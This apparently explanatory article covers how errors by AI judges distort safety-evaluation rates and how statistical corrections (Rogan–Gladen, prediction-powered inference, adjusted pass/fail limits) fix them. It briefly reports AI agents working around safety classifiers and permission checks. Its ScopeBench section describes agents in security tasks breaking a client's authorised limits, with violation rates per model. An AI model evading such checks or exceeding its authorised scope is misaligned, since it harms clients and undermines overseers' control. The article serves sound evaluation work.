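# Which safety evaluation results survive grading errors

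## What is a grading error, and how does it enter a reported number?

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI model does something harmful, deceptive or otherwise unwanted. Evaluators send the model a set of prompts, collect its responses, and have a grader label each one as showing the unwanted behaviour or not. The reported figure is the share of responses labelled as showing it. Graders mislabel some responses, and those errors enter the figure. Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem for decades, because an imperfect test for a disease miscounts the sick in much the same way, and most of their mathematics applies here unchanged.

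A grader can be a person, a simple rule (such as a search for a leaked password) or another AI model, called a judge. Judges do much of the grading because people are too expensive at the scale of modern testing. OpenAI says that AI models grade the responses in its GPT-5 tests on a metric named "not_unsafe". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate". If that rate is 95%, the grader flagged the other 5% of completions. Researchers who attack models report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a grader decides that the attack obtained a harmful response.

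All of these are counts of labels. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when a developer calls a model safer than its predecessor, the claim means that the model scored better on tests someone built. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the judge from the "oracle" criterion, which is the verdict an expert would reach by applying the policy correctly. People want to know the oracle's verdicts, but the labels they get are the judge's. Most evaluation pipelines ignore the difference or work around it without modelling the judge's error rates, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

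### Where the label goes wrong

The grader can miss a harm. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that told a parent melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5, acting as judge, flagged this as regulated advice when it checked only the rule on such advice, but found no violation when it checked a long rulebook containing the same rule.

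The grader can also raise a false alarm. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI assistants that store past conversations, describes a judge that flagged a reply for leaking information about a fictional patient, Thomas Davis, even though the reply did not mention him.

The answer key can also be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 prompts that other researchers had written as violations of AI companies' usage policies, including one that asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they found one where complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly fine. A judge that detects compliance perfectly will still report harm on those two when a model complies with them. This error affects the final percentage the same way a false alarm does, but it's harder to catch because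 a human checker using the same faulty key will agree with the judge.

### Four cells and the terms that come from them

Measuring a grader's mistakes requires something to compare it with. A reference label is the label that the checkers treat as true, usually a careful human one, and a calibration set is a collection of responses that carry both a reference label and the grader's label. A positive is a response that shows the unwanted behaviour. (The word follows medical usage, where a positive test is bad news. Some papers on AI judges call a correct answer positive, which swaps the terms below.)

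Now take an invented judge, the example judge from here on, that flags 90% of harmful responses and leaves 95% of harmless ones alone. Give it 1,000 responses, 200 of them truly harmful. On average its labels fall like this:

| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags it** | 180 true positives | 40 false positives (false alarms) |
| **Judge does not flag it** | 20 false negatives (missed harms) | 760 true negatives |

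The true rate, known in medicine as prevalence, is the share of responses that are actually positive, here 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The flagged rate is the share that the grader labels positive, here 220 in 1,000, or 22%.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the columns. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that the grader flags (180 of 200, or 0.90). Specificity is the share of truly harmless responses that it doesn't flag (760 of 800, or 0.95). The false-positive rate is one minus specificity, or 0.05. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A perfect grader has a J of 1, a grader that flags at random has a J of 0, and the example judge has a J of 0.85.

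Precision is the share of flagged responses that are truly positive. In the top row, that is 180 of 220, or 82%. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, precision changes whenever the true rate changes, even if the grader stays the same. It can be very low when real failures are rare. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes judges that monitored a company's AI products for schools. At first, only 0.6% of their flags were real failures.

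What an audit can measure also depends on which cells it fills. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on responses to adversarial attacks and found that false alarms inflate reported attack success rates, often severely. But its human labellers saw only responses that an automatic judge had already flagged. The audit therefore fills only the top row for that judge, so it can measure the judge's precision but not its sensitivity.

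### From the true rate to the flagged rate

Flags come from two places. Truly positive responses make up a share of the test equal to the true rate, and the grader flags them at a rate equal to its sensitivity. Everything else is negative, and the grader flags that part at its false-positive rate. Add the two:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

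flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate

This is a straight line. It starts at the false-positive rate, because a model that never misbehaves still collects false alarms, and it climbs with slope J. For the example judge, the flagged rate is 5% plus 0.85 times the true rate, so each extra percentage point of real harm adds only 0.85 of a point to the reported figure. A grader with a J of 0 gives a flat line, and its flagged rate carries no information about the model at all. (Anyone who knows sensitivity and specificity can also read the line backwards, from flagged rate to true rate, which is the Rogan–Gladen correction.)

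| True rate | Flagged rate | Error in points | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | +5 | 0% |
| 1% | 5.85% | +4.85 | 15% |
| 20% | 22% | +2 | 82% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 90% |
| 50% | 47.5% | −2.5 | 95% |
| 100% | 90% | −10 | 100% |

The same judge overstates harm at the top of the table and understates it at the bottom. The switch happens where false alarms and missed harms are equally numerous, that is, where

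(1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate) = (1 − sensitivity) × true rate

The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate (one minus sensitivity). For the example judge, that is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or one third. Among 1,000 responses at that rate, the judge wrongly flags about 33 of the 667 harmless ones and misses about 33 of the 333 harmful ones, so the reported percentage is correct even though about 67 individual labels are wrong.

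*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same linear relation between the true and reported rates, and the same switch from overstating to understating. Its running example is a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. With this judge, the reported rate of wrong answers is too high when the true rate is below 25% and too low when it is above 25%.

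The harm rate at which a grader's false positives and false negatives cancel depends on the grader. For a lenient judge with sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.99, that rate is about 3%, so the judge would understate harm on almost any test where harm is common enough to notice. We therefore can't tell whether a reported rate is too high or too low just from knowing that the judge makes mistakes.

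### More responses do not help

A larger test reduces random error, but it doesn't make grading mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. The number of responses doesn't appear in the identity, so the gap between the flagged rate and the true rate stays the same.

Suppose the true rate is 1% and the example judge grades 1,000 responses. The judge will flag around 5.85% of them, with a 95% confidence interval (the usual range for sampling error) of roughly 4.4% to 7.3%. With 100,000 responses, the interval narrows to about 5.7% to 6.0%. Both intervals exclude the true rate. The larger sample only gives a more precise measurement of how often the judge flags a response. In *Reflection on modern methods*, van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) list five myths about measurement error in epidemiology, and the first is that a large sample can make up for it. A large sample brings the estimate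 closer to its expected value, they explain, but that value may be no closer to the truth.

### Why agreement with humans is not enough

Studies of judges often report agreement (or accuracy), the share of responses on which the judge and the reference label match. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, examined 13 studies that compared judges with experts this way and found agreement between 0.66 and 0.96, with a median of 0.83. Even when agreement is 0.95, the reported rate might not be close to the true rate.

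The disagreement rate is false alarms plus missed harms, while the error in the flagged rate is false alarms minus missed harms. If a judge disagrees with the reference on 10% of responses, its flagged rate could be 10 points too high, 10 points too low, or exactly right. When the true rate is 1%, the example judge agrees with the reference on 95% of responses but overstates the rate of harm almost sixfold. When the true rate is one third, it agrees on only 93%, but its reported rate is exactly right. A grader that never flags anything scores 99% agreement on a test where 1% of responses are harmful.

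Audits have found large grading errors in both directions. *Remembering More, Risking More* had a human check 855 replies from assistants running without memory. The judge and the human agreed on 95% of the replies, but the judge flagged 13.3% and the human flagged 9.7%. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) checked a judge that looked for sensitive diagnoses in 300 generated texts, and reports 85% agreement. The judge had no false negatives, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were false, so its reported rate was 17%, compared with just under 11% from the reference labels.

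*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found the reverse with four judges of medical answers. On 50 answers, the judge GPT-5.5 passed 16 that the human rater had marked inappropriate and failed only one that the human had accepted, so it reported a rate of inappropriate answers 30 percentage points below the human's. The other three judges were also too lenient, but by less.

Some studies report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would occur by chance, but kappa doesn't show the direction of the bias either. Swapping the false alarms and missed harms in the four-cell table leaves kappa unchanged but reverses the sign of the bias. Readers need sensitivity and specificity reported separately, or the four counts themselves.

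### Equal and differential error

If a judge has the same sensitivity and the same specificity on two models' responses, both models are on the same line relating the true rate to the reported rate. Epidemiologists call this kind of error nondifferential. If either sensitivity or specificity differs between the models, the error is differential, and each model has its own line.

Equal error still distorts the gap. With the example judge, true rates of 10% and 20% become flagged rates of 13.5% and 22%, so a gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.5. Differential error can widen the gap instead. The human audit in *Remembering More, Risking More* also covered 855 replies that assistants with memory gave to the same messages. The judge's false-positive rate on those replies was 16.5%, against 4.5% without memory. Memory raised the rate of unsafe replies by 11 points according to the human labels, but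 by 20 points according to the judge's. If the judge had kept its no-memory error rates on both sets, it would have shown a rise of about 10 points. So roughly half of the increase it reported came from flagging replies more readily when the assistant had memory.

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still distort the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The expected reported rates are 46% and 60%. The judge makes more misses than false alarms on the first system's outputs and more false alarms than misses on the second's, and that alone makes equally safe systems look 14 points apart. In worse cases, differential error makes the less safe system look safer.

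Differential error can arise in many ways. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports Google guidance that judges may favour longer answers and give higher scores to models related to themselves. Hiding the model's name from the judge probably won't fix this, because the answer's style remains. Van Smeden and colleagues describe a parallel in medicine. People with a strong family history of a disease may recall that history more accurately, and they are also more likely to fall ill later, so the error in the reported history is differential even though nobody knew the outcome when they answered.

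### The four kinds of result

How much grading errors matter depends on the kind of result drawn from the labels. An overall rate is one percentage for one model on one test, such as a safe completion rate. A ranking orders several models on the same test, or says which of two is better. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model responded badly to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. A breakdown by category splits the result into areas of harm, such as self-harm, child safety and election integrity. An estimate of a rare behaviour gives the frequency of something that almost never happens, such as the attempts to work around safety classifiers and permission checks that Anthropic's monitoring caught in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

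## How far off is an overall rate, and how is it corrected?

With the example judge, an overall rate can be anywhere from 5 points too high to 10 points too low, depending on the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction removes that error. It starts from the line that links the two rates:

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate

Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides and dividing by J gives

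true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The subtraction removes the false alarms that would occur even if every response were harmless. The division scales up the remainder, because each point of real harm adds less than a point to the flagged rate. If the example judge flags 22% of responses, subtracting 5 points leaves 17, and dividing by 0.85 gives a corrected rate of 20%.

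If the flagged rate is below the false-positive rate, the corrected rate is negative, and analysts set it to zero. A negative rate can occur by chance, especially when real failures are rare, or because the false-positive rate was measured on responses unlike those in the test.

### What the correction costs

The formula treats sensitivity and specificity as known, but evaluators have to estimate them from a calibration set, and any error in the estimates passes into the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate (the square of its standard error) as

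[ F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + T² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

F is the flagged rate among n test responses, and T is the corrected rate. Se and Sp are the estimated sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of negative and positive responses in the calibration set. The first term is the sampling error from the n test responses. The second comes from estimating specificity on only m₀ negatives, and the third from estimating sensitivity on only m₁ positives.

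Dividing by J² magnifies all three. The variance grows by a factor of 1.4 for the example judge, which is tolerable, but by a factor of 6.25 for a judge with a J of 0.4, which makes the margin of error two and a half times as wide.

Suppose the example judge flags 22% of 1,000 responses, and its error rates are estimated from a calibration set of 100 positives and 100 negatives. Correcting for those error rates changes the estimate from 22% ± 2.6 points to 20% ± 5.2 points (95% confidence), which removes a 2-point bias but doubles the margin of error.

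The calibration negatives account for 59% of the variance, the test itself for 34%, and the calibration positives for 7%. The negatives contribute the most because 80% of the responses are harmless, so a small error in the false-positive rate applies to most of the test. Grading more test responses would help only a little, because this calibration set leaves a margin of ±4.3 points even with an unlimited test set.

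### When correction pays

An estimate can miss because it is biased or because it is noisy. The mean squared error, which is the bias squared plus the variance, counts both. Its square root is the typical size of a miss, which in the example is 2.4 points for the raw figure and 2.7 for the corrected one. So at this sample size the raw figure is slightly closer to the truth on average, even though it is biased.

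This result depends on the true rate. The table keeps the same judge, the same 1,000 responses and the same 200 calibration labels.

| True rate | Bias of the raw figure | Typical miss, raw | Typical miss, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +4.9 points | 4.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 10% | +3.5 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 20% | +2.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 33.3% | 0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 50% | −2.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 80% | −7.0 | 7.1 | 3.3 |

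The corrected estimate is off by about the same amount whatever the true rate is, while the raw estimate is accurate only near the rate where false alarms and missed harms cancel out. For this judge and these sample sizes, the raw estimate is more accurate when the true rate is between about 18% and 49%, and the corrected estimate is more accurate outside that range.

Correction makes the rate more accurate when the squared bias is larger than the variance that the correction adds. In the example, the bias has to exceed roughly 2.3 points. More human labels lower this threshold. With about 140 calibration responses of each kind instead of 100, the corrected figure is also more accurate at a true rate of 20%. More test responses don't have this effect. Even with 100,000 of them, the raw figure is still off by 2.0 points and the corrected one by 2.2.

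Correction is still useful when the raw figure is closer, because the raw figure's confidence interval is wrong. If the true rate is 20%, the raw 95% interval contains it only about two times in three. Lee and colleagues simulated a worse judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, using 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration labels. The raw interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values near the point where the errors cancel. The corrected interval contained it close to 95% of the time at every true rate they tried.

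Lee and colleagues also prove that the corrected rate has less bias than the raw one once the calibration set is large enough, and for a good judge a very small set is enough. But a less biased estimate can still be further from the truth most of the time, as the 20% row shows, so this proof doesn't settle whether to correct a particular result.

### A better interval, and where to spend the labels

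The simple margin of ±5.2 points relies on an approximation that works badly for small calibration sets. If a judge makes no mistakes on 20 negatives, its estimated specificity is exactly 1, and the formula assigns that estimate no uncertainty. Lee and colleagues therefore use an adjusted interval taken from earlier work on medical tests. Before calculating the interval, their method adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each half of the calibration set, and about two flagged and two unflagged responses to the test set. It also shifts the interval's centre slightly. In the example, the adjusted interval runs from 13.7% to 24.8%, compared with 14.8% to 25.2% from the simple formula.

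They then ask how to divide a fixed number of human labels between positives and negatives. Their rule, which holds approximately for accurate judges, is

m₀ / m₁ = (unflagged share / flagged share) × √(false-positive rate / miss rate)

In this example, the ratio is (0.78 / 0.22) × √(0.05 / 0.10), or about 2.5 negatives for each positive. Splitting the 200 labels into 143 negatives and 57 positives, instead of 100 of each, narrows the margin from ±5.2 points to ±4.9. Nobody knows the two error rates beforehand, so the procedure starts with a small pilot, for example 10 responses of each kind, to estimate them and set the split.

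However, an evaluator can't pick out positives and negatives in advance, because a response's reference label is unknown until somebody labels it. At a true rate of 20%, a random sample of 200 responses contains about 160 negatives and 40 positives, which also gives a margin of ±4.9 points. Collecting 100 positives by random sampling would take about 500 human labels. In this example, the even split is less precise and more expensive than labelling a random sample.

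### Would the human labels do better alone?

If people are going to label 200 responses anyway, they could report the share they found harmful and avoid judge error altogether. At a true rate of 20%, this estimate has a margin of ±5.5 points, so the judge and the correction narrow that margin only slightly.

Lee and colleagues work out when the judge helps. They compare the same number of human labels used in the two ways, and let the number of judge labels grow without limit. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity both equal q, Rogan–Gladen has the smaller variance when

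T(1 − T) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

with T now the true rate. A judge with q = 0.95 beats human labels alone when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. With q = 0.90, the range shrinks to between 17% and 83%. Below q = 0.854 there is no true rate at which the judge helps.

The left side of the inequality is the variance of a single human label. It is largest when the true rate is 50% and approaches zero near 0% and 100%, where almost every label is the same. The right side doesn't depend on the true rate, because the judge's errors are uncertain no matter how safe the model is. So the judge helps least on safety tests where the model nearly always behaves well. For the example judge at a true rate of 1%, the corrected estimate has almost seven times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone.

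### Prediction-powered inference

Human labels on a random sample of the test responses show the judge's error rates and also give a direct estimate of how many responses are harmful. Rogan–Gladen uses only the error rates, so it also wastes information. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses both and doesn't need to estimate sensitivity or specificity.

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 responses, and people and the judge both label another 200 chosen at random from the same test. The steps are:

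1. Calculate the judge's flagged rate on the 1,000 responses. This is 22%.
2. Calculate the flagged rate on the 200 responses. On average the judge flags 44 of them, again 22%.
3. Calculate the rate in the human labels for those 200. On average people mark 40 as harmful, or 20%.
4. Subtract the judge's average excess, 22% − 20% = 2 points, from the first figure. The estimate is 20%.

As a formula:

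PPI estimate = flagged rate on the test + (human rate − flagged rate on the calibration sample)

The method works because the average difference between judge and human labels on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average difference on the whole test. A bad judge makes these differences more variable, which widens the interval but doesn't bias the result.

With a bad enough judge, the interval becomes wider than the one from the human labels alone. A tuned version called PPI++ prevents this by choosing how much weight to give the judge:

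tuned estimate = human rate + λ × (flagged rate on the test − flagged rate on the calibration sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the human labels alone. The best λ is higher when the judge tracks the human labels closely and when the test is much larger than the calibration sample. In the example it is about 0.66. This is how the methods compare, all with a true rate of 20%, 1,000 judged responses and 200 random human labels:

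| Method | Typical miss | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw flagged rate | 2.4 points | ±2.6, centred 2 points too high |
| Human labels alone | 2.8 | ±5.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.5 | ±4.9 |
| PPI | 2.2 | ±4.2 |
| Tuned PPI | 1.9 | ±3.7 |

The raw figure again narrowly beats Rogan–Gladen, but both versions of PPI beat the raw figure. So whether 200 human labels are enough to make correction worthwhile depends on the method as well as the judge.

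The table's ranking of the corrections holds beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. They also show that for yes-or-no labels, optimally tuned PPI reaches the lowest variance any well-behaved method can achieve from these data. Fitting the true rate, sensitivity and specificity together by maximum likelihood reaches the same limit.

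The correction methods differ most in interval width when the judge is weak. In simulations with 2,000 responses, of which people labelled 1% to 10%, Chen and colleagues found that tuned PPI intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary PPI intervals. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6 (a J of 0.2), Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as tuned PPI intervals.

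They then tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers. They took three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, each with between 414 and 494 votes, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. A random 10% of the votes served as the calibration set. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
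|---|---|
| Tuned PPI and maximum likelihood | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Ordinary PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |

A win rate can only lie between 0 and 1, so an interval 0.96 wide excludes almost nothing. The uncorrected intervals were worse, because for three of the six combinations of judge and pairing they never contained the true win rate.

These judges were poor, though, with estimated J between 0.14 and 0.46. With 41 to 49 human votes and no judge, the usual formula gives an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so even the best correction here gave no visible improvement over the human votes alone. The experiment is strong evidence against using Rogan–Gladen with a weak judge and a few dozen labels, but much weaker evidence that correcting such a judge is worthwhile.

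Lee and colleagues got more usable Rogan–Gladen intervals on a different set of Chatbot Arena votes. GPT-4.1-mini judged six older models, and 10% of the votes served as the calibration set. The 95% intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide and contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits.

The later conference version of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes the calibration approach as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same labelling budget. Rogan–Gladen has the advantage when, for example, a laboratory has already measured its judge's error rates on thousands of responses, because it can apply those rates to each new model without new human labels. In the example, this would give a margin of about ±3.0 points. PPI needs a new random sample from every test it corrects, because it assumes that the judge's average excess is the same in the sample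 as in the full test, and that excess changes with the true rate. Rogan–Gladen assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which may also be false.

Other methods refine the same idea. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds the judge's error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, and one version lets those rates vary between kinds of output. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) addresses study design. The judge rates everything, people rate a subsample, and the evaluator can use Kim's variance formula to work out beforehand how many ratings of each sort the study needs. Kim also finds it efficient to put more of the human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly.

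### How many human labels can a judge save?

There is a ceiling on what any of these corrections can achieve. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, measure the benefit as a multiplier on human labels. A multiplier of 2 means that 100 human labels plus the judge are as informative as 200 human labels without it. With unlimited judge labels, the best possible multiplier is

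1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. For the example judge at a true rate of 20%, r is 0.82 and the multiplier is about 3.1, so 200 human labels could do the work of roughly 600. At a true rate of 5% the multiplier falls to 1.7, and at 1% it is 1.15. The judge hasn't changed. There are just fewer true positives for it to find among its false alarms, and the correlation drops.

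The paper's main theorem shows that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the multiplier is at most 2, however many responses the judge grades and whichever unbiased correction the evaluator chooses. This is a serious limit for evaluating the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

In a safety test, the model isn't answering questions with a right answer, so "accurate" has to be defined differently. By the same algebra, a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of 2 whenever its mistakes are at least as common as the unwanted behaviour. The example judge makes mistakes on about 5% of responses when harm is uncommon, so this limit applies once the true rate of harm is below roughly 5.3%. A better judge would lower that threshold but not remove it.

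Dorner and colleagues tested the savings on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, a set of conversations. The multiplier rarely exceeded 2, and did so only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. They also show that the agreement rate is a poor guide to the savings, for the same reason that it is a poor guide to bias. To decide whether a judge is worth using, an evaluator needs to know its correlation with human labels on the test in question, which a small pilot can measure.

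### Why shuffling the judge's labels doesn't remove bias

Some evaluators account for grading errors with a simulation called Monte Carlo perturbation. They randomly flip some of the judge's labels according to its measured error rates, then recalculate the final percentage. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range of results. A narrow range does not necessarily mean that grading errors hardly matter.

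In the example, the simulation moves the count further from the true number. The judge flagged 220 of 1,000 responses, and the true number is 200. Each simulated round removes 10% of the flags to imitate missed harms and adds flags to 5% of the unflagged responses to imitate false alarms. On average, that removes 22 flags and adds 39, which leaves 237.

The simulation moves the estimate further from the true rate because it adds random flips to labels that already contain the judge's errors. The true harm rate is 20%, but the judge's labels give 22% and the perturbed labels give 23.7%. The middle 95% of simulated results runs from about 22.2% to 25.2%, a range of only ±1.5 points that contains neither the true rate nor the judge's 22%. Centring that range on 22% would hide the added error without removing the judge's original 2-point bias.

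The mistake is to redraw labels using sensitivity and specificity, which describe how likely the judge is to flag a response whose true label is known. The simulation starts from the judge's label, so it should use the chance that a response with that label is truly harmful. For a flagged response, that chance is the judge's precision, 82% in the example. For an unflagged response, it is the share of unflagged responses that are harmful, 20 in 780 or 2.6%. Redrawing every label with those two probabilities gives the correct average of 20%.

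That version corrects the bias, but its spread of about ±1.4 points is still too narrow. It leaves out the test's sampling error and the uncertainty from estimating the two probabilities with a limited number of human labels. A narrow band from label-flipping alone is therefore not evidence that the reported rate is close to the truth. To include both sources of error, the simulation would also have to resample the test and the calibration set in every round, which takes more computing and gives roughly the same result as the corrected intervals.

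### ScopeBench: raw and adjusted rates side by side

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of figure. It tests whether AI agents doing authorised security work stay within the client's limits. In each of its 30 tasks, the agent has to recover a hidden code that it can reach only by breaking those limits. In one task, the agent may look for a helpdesk ticket but can read it only by changing its owner, which is forbidden.

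Any agent that submits the code has therefore committed a violation, and a simple script can prove it. But an agent can also break the rules without finding the code, or find it without submitting it. So a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read the record of every run that the script hadn't caught. Across eight models with 180 runs each, the script proved 227 violations and the judge reported 331 more.

The correction applies only to the judge's part. If m is the share of runs with a proved violation and q is the share of the remaining runs that the judge flagged, then

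adjusted violation rate = m + (1 − m) × (q + specificity − 1) / J

To measure the judge's errors, one expert labelled 100 of the runs that the script hadn't caught, without seeing the model's name or the judge's verdict. Half were runs the judge had flagged and half were not. The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flagged runs and found no violations in the 50 unflagged ones. After reweighting the sample to match the full set of runs, Caldwell and colleagues used a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 90.5%. They report the share of runs that stayed within limits. Turned into violation rates, with 95% intervals, the results for four of the models are:

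| Model | Proved by script | Flagged by judge among the rest | Raw violation rate | Adjusted violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large Thinking | 4.4% | 9.3% | 13.3% (7.2–20.6) | 4.4% (0.6–13.3) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4.4% | 20.9% | 24.4% (13.3–36.7) | 16.5% (4.4–30.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4% | 22.7% | 30.0% (18.3–42.8) | 22.6% (9.2–36.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.2% | 49.2% | 65.6% (52.2–78.3) | 61.9% (47.0–76.0) |

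The correction barely changes Sonnet 4.6's rate but cuts Trinity's to a third. Trinity's judge-flagged share, 9.3%, is slightly below the judge's false-positive rate of 9.5%, so the formula gives a negative number. That is set to zero, which leaves only the violations that the script proved. Some of the 16 runs the judge flagged may still contain real violations, but a judge with this false-positive rate would be expected to flag about that many runs of a model with no further violations.

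Correcting for the judge's errors widened the intervals only a little, because most of the uncertainty was already there. With 30 tasks, the choice of tasks contributes more uncertainty than the judge's error rates do.

The correction also depended on which error rates were used. On an earlier set of 100 runs that five people had labelled, the same judge had a specificity of only 65.4%. Using that figure would have reduced the judge's contribution to zero for six of the eight models and lowered the adjusted violation rate for Opus 4.8 from 22.6% to 9.4%. The sensitivity of 100% is also uncertain, because finding no misses in 50 unflagged runs is compatible with misses in up to about 6% of such runs.

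Caldwell and colleagues present the raw rates as their main result and the adjusted rates as a check on how much judge error could matter. That seems about right, given that the audit relied on a single expert and 100 labels. They publish the proved violations, the judge's flags and its audited error rates, so a reader with better estimates of the error rates can redo the calculation.

### Pass-or-fail claims

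Sometimes a developer wants to establish only that the failure rate is below some limit, such as 5%. Comparing the flagged rate with that limit doesn't establish this. The example judge flags 5% of responses from a model that never fails, so that model would appear to exceed the limit in about half of tests. A lenient judge can make the more dangerous mistake of passing a model that fails too often. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.99, it would flag only 4.8% of responses from a model that fails 5.5% of the time, so the model would pass on a large enough test.

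Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, fix this by moving the limit instead of correcting the rate. They start by asking what flagged rate the judge would produce for a model exactly at the limit:

corrected limit = (1 − specificity) + J × limit

At a true rate equal to the 5% limit, the example judge's expected flagged rate is 5% + 0.85 × 5%, or 9.25%. A model passes only if its flagged rate is below 9.25% by a safety margin. The margin must cover chance variation in the test and errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity. The variance used to set it has the same three sources as the Rogan–Gladen variance, but is not divided by J² because the comparison uses the flagged rate itself.

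Suppose the developer accepts a 5% risk of passing a model that is exactly at the limit. With 1,000 test responses and 100 calibration responses of each kind, the margin is 3.7 points, so the model passes if the judge flags less than about 5.5% of its test responses. Very few models can meet that threshold, because even one that never fails has an expected flagged rate of 5% and would pass only about six times in ten. Increasing the calibration negatives from 100 to 1,000 raises the threshold to 7.4%, which a model can usually meet if its true failure rate is below about 2.8%.

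Using a small calibration set therefore makes the test harder to pass, which is appropriate for a safety claim. Feng and colleagues prove that the risk of passing an unsafe model stays at the chosen level, apart from an error term that shrinks as the samples grow. They warn that the approximations behind the proof become less reliable when calibration sets are very small or failures are very rare. They also warn against choosing a judge by its performance on the same labels later used to measure its error rates, since that would make the judge appear better than it is.

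Feng and colleagues ran their experiments on two collections of toxic or hateful comments and a set of harmful-request prompts. The corrected test kept false passes at around the intended 5%, and with good judges it recognised safe models more often than a test using the human labels alone. Tests based on PPI usually did better still. Feng and colleagues accept having less power than PPI because their method reports the judge's two error rates, so a developer can see which one needs improving. None of the practical tests matched an ideal version that knew the judge's error rates exactly. The paper calls this difference the "oracle gap", and only more calibration labels or reliable prior knowledge of the error rates can narrow it.

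They also derive the condition under which using the judge improves on using the human labels alone, and a strict limit requires a very good judge. With a limit of 25% and a model that truly fails 20% of the time, the example judge easily meets the condition. With a limit of 5% and a model that truly fails 2% of the time, which is closer to what a developer would want to certify, it misses the condition by a wide margin. The developer would do better to discard the judge's 1,000 verdicts and run the test on the human labels alone. If its sensitivity stayed at 0.90, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.5% to help.

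## Can a grader's measured error rates be trusted?

The corrections for grading error all estimate the grader's mistakes on a calibration set of responses and apply those estimates to the test set. They go wrong if the grader behaves differently on the two sets. Rogan–Gladen still works if the sets differ only in their share of harmful responses. But every method can fail if the test responses are harder or easier to grade than the calibration responses.

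### When only the true rate changes

Calibration sets often contain more harmful responses than the test does, because a random sample from a well-behaved model would have too few to estimate sensitivity. Suppose half of the calibration responses are harmful but only 20% of the test responses are, and the example judge has its usual error rates on both. Ignoring chance variation, the methods give these estimates:

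| Method | What it assumes is the same in both sets | Estimate of the 20% true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels on the calibration set alone | The true rate | 50% |
| Conditional calibration | Precision, and the share of unflagged responses that are harmful | 28.3% |
| Prediction-powered inference (PPI) | The judge's average excess over the human labels | 24.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 20% |

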